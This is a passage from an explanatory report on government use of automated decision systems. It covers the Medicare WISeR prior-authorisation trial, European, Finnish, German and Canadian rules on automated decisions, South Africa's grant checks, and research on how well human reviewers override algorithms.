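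Reversals are a stronger check on refusals. The company gets nothing if it approves a resubmission within 120 days of the first decision, and CMS takes the payment back if an appeal succeeds later. A refusal also costs the company a clinician's time. If that costs $60, refusing a doubtful request pays off as long as more than one refusal in four stands. With a benchmark of $20,000, it pays off if more than one in 80 stands. The incentive to refuse is strongest for expensive treatments, which hospitals would also be least willing to provide first and appeal afterwards.

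The company earns nothing by approving the request. The regional contractors have no financial stake in the result, because CMS reimburses the cost of their reviews.

The benchmark may also overstate what Medicare saves. If the bus driver cannot have her injection and later has an operation, Medicare may spend more than before, but the company still gets its $240. The company earns nothing, however, from requests that doctors never make, so Medicare keeps all of those savings.

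An exemption for reliable doctors has a similar weakness. From July 2026, doctors with at least ten requests and an approval rate of 90 per cent can skip the reviews for at least a year. A second refusal in ten requests would keep a doctor in the system, where the company can earn money from refusing her later requests. The guide does not specify whether a request that the company approves on resubmission counts towards the 90 per cent. CMS does forbid companies to raise the threshold.

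CMS could remove the incentive to refuse by paying a flat fee for each decision, but the company would then have less reason to look for waste. As a compromise, CMS could charge the company for every refusal that the company or an appeal body later reverses, so that it would lose money on a careless refusal as well as forgo its payment.

### What the first year's figures show

The best-known approval figures come from Texas, where Cohere Health reviews the requests. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, citing Washington Post Intelligence, reports that the company approved about 62 per cent of requests on first submission and 84 per cent after physician review. More than half of the requests not approved at first were therefore approved later.

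The published figures do not show when the physicians stepped in. If they did so before the company sent out a refusal, they often disagreed with the software and were doing more than confirming its results. If they did so only after a doctor resubmitted the request, many patients who qualified had to wait for a second attempt.

The American Academy of Sleep Medicine notes that EFF's lawsuit compares the Texas figures with a national approval rate of 92 per cent in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. The comparison is loose because CMS chose treatments for the trial that it thought doctors overused, so even a perfect reviewer would probably refuse a larger share of requests.

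EFF obtained other figures by suing CMS for its records. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Innovaccer, the company assigned to Ohio, had told CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. An automatic approval in this trial may therefore involve no AI judgement.

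Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no letters. CMS questioned Virtix about blank letters and its "denial patterns", and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments over a late online portal. Genzeon said it had fixed most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said the problems had not affected its clinical reviews, but a review doesn't help a patient if the doctor never hears the result.

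These letters are evidence of real oversight. Withholding all of a company's pay is a much harsher penalty than the quality adjustment. CMS wrote to Virtix after providers complained. Such fire-alarm oversight should work better here than in Australian home care, because hospitals have staff who can complain on a patient's behalf.

Hanson describes an April survey by Washington's hospital association, in which 16 hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. Hospitals have an interest in fewer reviews, and 16 of them in one state cannot represent the whole trial. But the internal records from CMS make the complaints about delay more credible, at least for the first months.

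CMS does not seem to have published full results for all six states. Bloomberg Law's *Democrats Press Oz for Transparency on AI Medicare Denials* (2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers asked CMS for comprehensive data in June. The missing figures include how often appeals succeed and how often clinicians approve requests the software flagged. EFF points out that little is known about how the AI systems work or what data their developers trained them on.

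### Waste and its remedy

CMS has good reason to act. Medicare spent $5.8 billion in 2022 on 31 services that are more likely to harm patients than help them, according to the Lown Institute's *Overuse costs Medicare billions. Will WISeR be the fix we need?*. Contractors manually review fewer than 1 per cent of claims, as GAO notes, so a doctor who bills for needless injections is unlikely to be caught. CMS says the trial does not change what Medicare covers. If the companies apply the existing rules correctly, patients should lose only treatment that Medicare was never supposed to pay for.

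Doctors and patients have nonetheless called the trial "horrendous" and full of red tape, according to Tahir's *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026). The American Medical Association warned CMS in 2025 that incomplete or biased training data could lead to wrong refusals. It also saw a "clear risk" in paying companies by the volume of services they deny.

The objection to the payment would also apply to a company that used only human reviewers, since it would have the same incentive. Software strengthens the objection because it can very cheaply find a possible reason for refusal in thousands of files. The clinician is supposed to guard against this, but she works for the company that earns money when she confirms a refusal.

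### Attempts to end the trial

In May 2026 GAO concluded that the notice was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that it was only guidance and that the trial did not alter anyone's rights. GAO replied that doctors in the six states have little choice about taking part, and that changing who decides a claim, and how the government pays the decision-maker, could change the result.

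GAO's decision did not stop the trial, but it opened a special procedure through which Congress can cancel a rule. Olsen (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that an attempt to end the trial this way failed in the Senate on 16 July, by 46 votes to 50 along party lines.

Some Republicans also oppose the trial. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the trial running. The law expires on 11 December 2026, so legislators could try again to cut off the money in the next spending law. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, but a repeal would still need the president's signature or enough votes to overcome a veto.

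EFF is suing for records, not to end the trial. CMS has made smaller changes itself. Since April, it has let companies approve part of a request and refuse the rest. This can spare patients a full refusal, but companies can still earn money from the part they refuse.

CMS may also add companies, regions and services in later years. A June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the possible additions. A three-day wait for an answer would be much more dangerous for some of those patients than for the bus driver.

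## What general law requires before a machine may decide

The agency that runs the American Medicare trial requires a clinician to review every refusal, but it could change that rule. General laws on automated decisions bind many authorities, including ones that had no automated system when legislators wrote the law. Germany and Finland limit which decisions an authority may automate. EU law focuses on when a person must be available to step in, while Canada requires stronger safeguards where a wrong decision could do more harm.

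Each of them would give quite different protection to the man with Parkinson's disease whose disability allowance a program set at the low rate.

### Permission to automate

Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has had a rule on full automation, section 35a, since 2017. According to the German text on Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue a fully automated decision if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. *Discretion* is the freedom to choose what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to close a noisy bar or only warn its owner. A *margin of appreciation* is room to judge whether a condition is met at all, as when an examiner marks an essay.

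Section 35a leaves the legislature to decide what to automate. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, report that authorities have barely used full automation so far. Their examples of its use are notices for the broadcasting fee and vehicle registration.

The disability allowance would fall under Germany's separate code for social benefits, which is looser and allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. The tax code has a similar rule. A tax return goes to a person if risk software flags it, an official picks it at random, or the taxpayer asks for this in a special field on the form. The social code does not specify how a claimant should ask for a person.

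German authorities that automate decisions must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would miss. If a claimant wrote that his tremor varies from day to day, the authority would have to consider the note, whereas Australia's home-care algorithm does not use free text.

If an authority automates a decision without legal permission, scholars think the decision is usually unlawful but not void, so it stands until somebody challenges it. A court that treats the breach as only an error of form may disregard it. The flaw is more serious if the law required discretion, because the program could not have exercised any.

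Seven German states have copied section 35a, but Bavaria's 2022 law drops section 35a's ban on automating discretionary decisions. It instead requires regular checks that the algorithms are appropriate, objective and cost-effective. Authorities must also offer advice and hearings by non-digital means.

Finland legislated for automated decisions only after its authorities had been making them for years. The parliamentary ombudsman found that the tax authority's automated decisions had no legal basis (Nordic Council of Ministers, 2024). Finnish officials are also personally liable for their decisions under criminal law, and it was unclear who would be responsible for a decision made by a program. Parliament passed a reform that took effect on 1 May 2023.

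The reform added a chapter on automated decisions to the Administrative Procedure Act, published by Finlex (2003). A program may decide only by rules that a person wrote in advance, which excludes machine learning. It may not decide anything that needs case-by-case consideration, unless an official has assessed that part first. For the disability allowance, a caseworker could judge how much help the man needs and let the program set the rate from her assessment.

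In Finland, the claimant must be able to demand a full review, free of charge and decided by a person, unless the program grants everything the claimant asked for and nobody else is affected. The American trial also treats approvals and refusals differently, but it requires a clinician to act before a refusal, whereas in Finland a person steps in only afterwards and only on request.

Finland has a separate law for tax and customs, which since January 2024 has also let programs decide some reviews. The Nordic Council of Ministers notes that this law allows more automation than the general one but drew 27 expert opinions, compared with more than 60 for the general law. Finnish Customs does not automate sanctions.

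### Naming the people who answer for the program

Finland's most unusual step was to attach responsibility to the people who maintain a system. The amending act, Finlex's *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), requires an authority to do the following:

- Name one person responsible for quality before launch and one responsible for monitoring and errors afterwards.
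- Have someone check that the written rules are lawful, and record who approved them and when.
- Publish a "deployment decision" that gives the legal grounds and identifies who took it.
- Be able to show, for at least five years, which rules decided each case and where a person took part.

Employees who carry out these duties face the same criminal liability as officials, except that they cannot lose their office as a punishment.

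The KEHA Centre, a state body that supports Finland's employment services, for example, uses automation for statements about jobseekers that affect their unemployment benefit. KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024) names the head of unit who proposed the system and the director who approved it. If a jobseeker volunteers a statement during a hearing, the case goes to an official.

The document also shows two weaknesses. First, the centre automates cases that officials have always decided the same way, as well as cases in which the law gives a clear answer. The software can therefore turn an office habit into a rule, even if the habit was based on a poor reading of the law. Second, a jobseeker cannot appeal against the statement itself. She can ask the employment authority to reconsider it, or wait until another body uses it to decide her benefit and appeal against that decision.

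Both countries' rules also leave a large gap, because they apply only when no person takes part in the decision. PRH, the Finnish patent and registration office, explains that software that drafts decisions for an official falls outside the Finnish rules. Traficom, the transport agency, likewise bars learning AI only from its automated decisions. An authority could therefore let a learning system draft every decision and have an official click "confirm".

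### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and contains suitable safeguards.

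Governments mostly rely on the third exception. Finnish Customs describes the 2023 reform as the law that permits its automated decisions despite the GDPR's prohibition. Automated decisions about a disability allowance must meet a further condition, because health data have extra protection. Without the claimant's explicit consent, the government would have to show a substantial public interest.

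The rule's scope then depends on the word "solely". The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted it in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA disclosed little. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

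The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have nobody to ask for a useful explanation, because the lender that makes the decision does not know how SCHUFA produced the score, and SCHUFA could deny having decided anything.

By the same reasoning, the allowance program may have made the decision even if a caseworker signed it. If caseworkers change only 3 results in every 1,000, a claimant could argue that they rely heavily on the program. The argument would be much weaker if they changed 200. But careful caseworkers would also change few results if the program were very accurate, so a court would want to know how long they spend on each file and what they read.

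Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report the objection that the judgment weakens legal protection because it replaces a clear test, whether a person took part, with an uncertain one that claimants may find hard to prove is met. The objection has some merit, but an agency could pass the clear test by having an employee click to approve each decision. A better solution would be to keep the court's test and require agencies to publish how often their staff depart from the program's output, since they already have the records.

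In a second case on credit scoring, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to them, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough.

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that it would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into something weaker. The difference matters in doubtful cases, because under a prohibition an authority that cannot show it meets an exception has to stop.

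Member states resisted the change to Article 22, and a compromise text described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) kept the prohibition. The text only clarified that a company may rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision, which matters little to a benefits office. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* had already welcomed an earlier draft for dropping the change.

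The member states settled their overall position on 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations on the final text can start only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until the two institutions agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

### An override that must exist

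The EU's AI Act takes a different approach from the GDPR. It places duties on the companies that build high-risk AI systems and on the bodies that use them. High-risk uses include deciding who gets essential public benefits. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so most of the programs that Finland's reform allows fall outside it. The GDPR still applies to those programs.

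Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily;
- interpret its results correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse a result;
- stop it safely.

Under Article 26, a public authority that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed endangers people's health, safety or rights.

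These articles require that an override be possible, but they do not require anyone to look at each case. A program that put the man on the low rate the same evening could comply if a trained caseworker had the power to change the rate. An arrangement in which nobody in the office may change the result would be much harder to defend. Although the government could point out that Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", a caseworker whom the law forbids to change a result hardly has the authority that Article 26 requires.

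No court has had to settle this, because these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the date for benefits and most other public uses is now 2 December 2027. Legislators separated the AI Act changes from the rest of the package so that they could extend the deadlines in time (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026), and they reached an agreement in May 2026 (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

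Member states' representatives confirmed the deal on 13 May and promised that the Council would approve it if Parliament did, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Parliament voted for its text on 16 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

The Act gives authorities even longer, until 2 August 2030, to bring systems they already use into compliance, unless they change the design significantly before then. A benefits office that starts using an AI system in November 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years without complying with Article 14.

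### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government matches safeguards to the possible harm. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, so a system is still covered when an official gives the final approval. Before launching a system, a department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publishes the result. The score places the system on one of four levels.

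| Level | Likely effect of a decision | May the system decide without a person? | Expert review | Who must approve its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Yes | None | No special approval |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Yes | At least one expert | No special approval |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | No, a person makes the final decision | At least one expert | The head of the department |
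| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | No, a person makes the final decision | At least two experts | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The allowance program could be at level II or level III. If it wrongly puts the man on the low rate, the agency can pay him the difference later, which suggests level II. But back pay cannot replace the help with washing and dressing that he went without, and if he falls while managing alone, the harm may be permanent. Level III seems right if a review takes six months. Level II would be easier to justify if the agency could reliably correct mistakes within two weeks.

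The questionnaire gives its answer as a percentage. Scores from 51 to 75 per cent mean level III, and scores from 26 to 50 per cent mean level II. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for its precautions, such as consulting people and checking its data, may reduce its score by 15 per cent. If the allowance program scored 56 per cent, then:

- 56 × 0.85 = 47.6

The program would move from level III to level II, and the agency would no longer need a person to make the final decision. The same would happen to any program with a score from 51 to 58 per cent. Lowering the score for precautions encourages agencies to take them, and some do make errors less likely. But a good privacy plan does not help someone who has been assigned the wrong rate, so it is a poor reason to stop requiring a caseworker to make the final decision.

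Finland's test protects people from machines that use judgement, while Canada's protects them from the consequences of a mistake, so the two countries can reach opposite answers about the same system. A formula that leaves nothing to judgement is suitable for automation in Finland even if it determines whether a family can pay its rent, but Canada would probably want a person to make that decision. A learning model that grants minor permits according to loose criteria would be unlawful in Finland but could run by itself in Canada. A benefits programme could apply both tests.

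The directive is weaker than a statute because departments assess their own systems and the Treasury Board can rewrite the rules without a vote in Parliament.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

A treaty is harder for one government to rewrite than its own laws. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Governments outside Europe may also join, and the EU, the United States, Canada and Japan have signed it.

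The convention requires its parties to ensure "adequate" transparency and oversight, suited to the context and the risk. Its rules on remedies are more specific. If an AI system could significantly affect human rights, the authorities must document it. People must get enough information to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed", and they must be able to complain to a competent authority. "Substantially informed" is similar in scope to the SCHUFA judgment, so a person might still be able to contest a decision that a caseworker signed.

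The convention has wide exceptions. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. Research on systems not yet in use is mostly exempt. For private companies, a party may either apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures". The definition of AI covers systems that infer how to produce their results, so it may not cover a simple benefits formula.

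The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. At the end of 2025, too few had done so. Once it is in force, a conference of the parties would monitor compliance, but the man with Parkinson's would have no new court to take his case to. The convention would help him mainly indirectly, because a government that wanted to abolish his right to contest the program's result would have to break an international promise or publicly withdraw from it.

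### South Africa's automated grant checks

The laws described so far mostly apply before or during a decision. A South African case shows what a court can do after a system has refused millions of people.

South Africa created the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with almost no money. It pays R370 a month, about US$23, and the government estimated that 18.3 million people were in the target group. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes the scheme and a lawsuit over it in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Regulations from April 2022 required people to apply online. Automated checks then compared each applicant with government databases and bank records, and in many cases the regulations treated the result as final.

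The checks could count any deposit as income. Suppose an unemployed woman receives R700 from her brother to buy medicine for their mother. She didn't earn the money and won't keep it, but the bank check finds a deposit and the system refuses her the grant. She can appeal only online, which is difficult if she has no data left on her phone.

According to Gaffley, the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. The 2022 regulations also changed the income limit, so the automated checks may not explain the whole fall. The government used the lower numbers to cut the grant's budget by billions of rands, which gave it little reason to look for wrongful refusals.

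The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, went to court in July 2023. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. It found that online-only applications affected the rights to equality and social security. The court objected to checks that measured the wrong thing and left people with no good way to correct them, but it did not ban automated decisions in general.

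An ordinary appeal would have helped one applicant, whereas this ruling was against the regulations that gave the system its right to decide. If the ruling is upheld, it will work much like revoking that right. But an appeal normally suspends a judgment in South Africa, so the government can keep using the checks in the meantime. The Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 25 August 2026, more than four years after the regulations took effect, which is a long wait for people who need the money for food. There seems to be no judgment yet.

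The checks would probably have passed Finland's test for what a program may decide, since they applied rules people had written in advance. They would have done worse on its other requirements, because Finnish law gives every refused applicant a free human review. Canada's directive would also have raised difficult questions before launch, since a wrongful refusal could leave someone hungry.

### Whether better AI would need less procedure

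All these laws rely heavily on procedure, such as documents, notices, reasons and reviews. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that AI could eventually let governments rely less on it.

Since before AI, American courts that cannot judge an expert agency's work have checked its procedure instead, and the required steps have accumulated. A recent revision of one air-quality limit changed a single number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page preamble.

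Caputo thinks the Supreme Court has responded by moving power from expert agencies to institutions that are easier to understand. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ended a 90-year-old precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. These agencies have lost much of their independence just as the government is adopting AI widely. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact.

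Caputo proposes three rules for such systems:

- A *Model and System Dossier* would record each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions.
- A *material-model-change trigger* would define when an update changes the rule the system applies, so that the agency must go through a formal procedure again.
- *Deference to audit* would make courts more willing to accept an agency's decisions if it had audited its AI to set standards.

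The second rule would close a gap in many delegations. If a minister orders a higher threshold for the allowance program's middle rate, the change should count as a new rule and go through a public process.

These proposals could work with current technology. Another suggestion, which Caputo calls speculative, depends on research into *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If researchers could reliably show that a system had pursued only authorised goals and considered only legally relevant facts, courts could check the decision itself and rely less on procedure.

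The argument is attractive where a procedure is a poor substitute for checking the result. If a tired official signs 200 decisions a day, her signature adds delay but little protection. A reliable test of the program would protect people better, and the agency could reuse it across many decisions.

But some procedures supply facts that even a well-aligned system lacks. The allowance program has no data showing that the man's tremor was unusually mild on the day of his assessment unless somebody asks him. Removing the hearing because the program is well aligned would make its decisions worse.

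Procedural requirements also restrain the people who give the instructions. A chatbot that followed instructions more closely would only have made the unlawful cancellation of the humanities grants more efficient. Similarly, in the South African checks, a program that followed the regulations perfectly would still have applied rules that the High Court found invalid.

Deferring to audits also has a weakness, because an audit measures how a system performs overall. Suppose an audit finds that the allowance program is right 98 per cent of the time. If the country decides 50,000 claims a month, 1,000 people would still get a wrong result each month, and the audit would not identify them. If judges deferred to the audit in individual appeals, those people would find it harder to win than they do now. Courts could avoid this by relying on a good audit when they judge the system as a whole, while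 still examining the claimant's own evidence afresh in each appeal.

Caputo acknowledges that the technology, the politics and the ability of agencies to carry out the plan are all uncertain. The dossier and the change trigger would be useful even if alignment research falls short, though both would add procedure at first. An agency that later wanted to remove a safeguard could run the system with and without it on similar cases and compare how many wrong decisions go uncorrected.

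## Whether people who can override a system do so well

Laws on automated decisions often rely on a person to notice and correct wrong results. That person can also change correct results, so overrides may reduce or increase a programme's errors.

### What a review adds and takes away

Suppose the disability allowance program decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 of them wrong. Caseworkers review every result. They correct 60 of the errors, but they also change 5 per cent of the 900 correct results, which creates 45 new errors. The agency ends up with 40 + 45 = 85 wrong decisions, only 15 fewer than before the review.

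If the caseworkers change 8 per cent of the 900 correct results, they create 72 new errors. Together with the 40 errors they leave uncorrected, that makes 112, compared with 100 without review. Review reduces the number of errors only if they change fewer than 60 of the correct results, or 6.7 per cent.

An agency therefore needs to know what share of the program's errors reviewers correct and what share of its correct results they spoil. Overrides are much easier to count, but an agency cannot work out either rate from their number alone. Caseworkers change 10.5 per cent of all results in the first case and 13.2 per cent in the second, and nobody could tell from those figures that one review helps and the other does harm.

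An audit of randomly chosen files can estimate both rates, but only if it includes cases that caseworkers did not override, because those cases contain the missed errors.

Review also becomes harder to justify as the program improves. The table assumes that reviewers always correct 60 per cent of its errors.

| Program's error rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Correct results they could spoil | Break-even rate |
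|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 800 | 15% |
| 10% | 60 | 900 | 6.7% |
| 2% | 12 | 980 | 1.2% |

A caseworker who changes 5 per cent of correct results to wrong ones is useful in the first two rows and harmful in the third, even though she works the same way in all three.

These sums weight all errors equally. If wrongly refusing help does three times as much harm as wrongly granting it, caseworkers who mostly raise awards may be worth having even when many of their changes are wrong.

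### Screeners who noticed faulty scores

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine too readily. People may fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or may act on a false alarm. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is to ignore a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

Some of the most encouraging evidence about overrides comes from Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline. Since August 2016, its screeners have used the county's 1-to-20 risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home is high enough, the model labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

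A technical fault gave the screeners some wrong scores, for instance because database queries returned zero when they should have found a record. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural test. The study analysed 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch, and compared the scores screeners saw with those the model should have produced.

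The screeners often noticed when the fault had made a score too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 per cent of the others. More than half of the underrated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

Screeners were less good at clearing families whose risk the model had overestimated. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases labelled mandatory and 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Some of these families may have needed a visit anyway. But below the highest scores, screeners hardly distinguished cases scored too high from those scored correctly. This is weaker evidence than the headline result that an override protects people against the state.

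The study's main benchmark was the score the model should have given, not what was happening to the child. The study is good evidence that people can notice when a score is miscalculated, but improving on a correctly calculated score is harder.

### Judges who overrode a working algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied that harder task in 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. A bail judge decides whether a defendant may go home before trial. Judges in this city could legally consider only the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. An algorithm estimated that risk and recommended release or detention, and the judges overrode its recommendation in 18 per cent of cases.

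A strict judge will see fewer released defendants get into trouble simply because she releases fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. If a judge released 80 per cent, they asked what would have happened if she had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores.

Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient judges had released many people similar to those whom strict judges detained. The researchers used the outcomes of those releases to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

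About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, their discretion raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent.

The other 10 per cent, about six judges, beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so they were probably making better use of facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance than the weaker judges to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and less to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

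The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, whereas the screeners had heard the call and could search the family's records. The two studies are compatible because people with extra information can catch a faulty score, while people with little time and little extra information mostly add random error to a good one.

An agency that wants to give the override only to its best reviewers will find them hard to identify. The skilled judges had about as much experience as the others, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. A reviewer's record is also unreliable when it covers only a few overrides. If a reviewer overrides 18 of 100 cases and each override has an even chance of being right, at least ten will be right about 41 per cent of the time.

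### Advice that people already agree with

Reviewers may also accept advice mainly when it fits what they already believe. In two Dutch experiments, participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so they showed no sign of automation bias. But in the second experiment, they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

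This selective pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with more than 1,300 civil servants. A recent Dutch government scandal over an algorithm that discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits may have made officials more careful. The experiments therefore show a risk that people will use advice selectively, but not that civil servants generally do so.

*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock system for predicting crime. The officers were selective, trusting and following the recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explanations of the recommendations made no difference to their trust.

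Such officers will reject advice that looks wrong to them, which helps when the advice is wrong, but they are likely to miss errors that look plausible. The caseworkers who catch 60 per cent of the allowance program's errors might catch nearly all those that look odd and almost none that fit a stereotype, such as when the program wrongly scores a young claimant as healthy. The agency would have to measure the share of errors caught separately for different groups of claimants to find out.

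### The European Commission's experiment

The largest recent experiment on this problem comes from the European Commission's own researchers. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recruited 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources in Italy and Germany. (They did the fieldwork in 2023, so the results predate the latest AI systems.)

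Each professional chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well. One group had no AI, a second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

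Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women on average. This preference disappeared when they used the fair AI, and they discriminated against women and Italians when they used the generic AI.

Yet the professionals followed neither system closely. Even when an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, according to *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference version of the research by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The paper concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

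Bankers with the generic AI did not benefit from departing from its advice. They chose borrowers who repaid 110 points on average, about the same as bankers without AI, and would have received 120 if they had always followed the advice. This 10-point gap is probably exaggerated, because the researchers trained the AI on the same 528 people and did not test it on new ones.

The experiment supports the bail study's finding that when people reject advice, their own decisions are often worse. It also complicates the usual worry about rubber-stamping, because these professionals ignored most of the advice and still absorbed some of its prejudice. The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system, but not the opposite fault of relying on it too little.

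### When the system writes its own argument

Unlike a risk score, a language model can write a persuasive case for its answer. A caseworker who reads a fluent summary of why the man with Parkinson's deserves the low rate may then look in his file for facts that confirm it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers and could see output from an AI that was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It concludes that giving such people meaningful help is far from simple.

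One remedy would be to have the caseworker record her own view before she sees the model's output. This would take longer, and she might then stick to her first opinion, so an agency should test it before making it a rule.

There seems to be no field study yet of how well officials override language models or AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research on software developers who supervise agents. Developers can often check an agent's work by running the program, but caseworkers have no such test for a disability award. The older findings on scores and recommendations are therefore the best available guide to how officials will behave, though they may be too optimistic.

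### What makes reviewers better or worse

*Time and workload.* Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). A caseworker with a seven-hour day has 21 minutes per file if she has 20 files, but only about four minutes if she has 100. If each file includes a doctor's report that takes ten minutes to read, she cannot properly check all 100. Clinicians in the American Medicare trial could face the same problem because they have no guaranteed minimum time for each case.

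De-Arteaga and colleagues think Allegheny's screeners did well partly because they could see the original records and had learned to make decisions before the score existed. New staff may never learn to decide without it, so the county's good results could fade as experienced screeners retire. An agency could prevent this by having staff decide some cases without the program.

Explanations are a less dependable aid. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after being told how the algorithm worked. In Allegheny, showing screeners the model's inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded them that they did not need to open the records.

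The professionals in the Commission's study complained in interviews that they never learned whether their decisions were right, and asked for guidance on when to override. Caseworkers have a similar problem. They may hear from people who appeal against a refusal, but hardly ever from people who received too much, so experience could make them more generous without making them more accurate.

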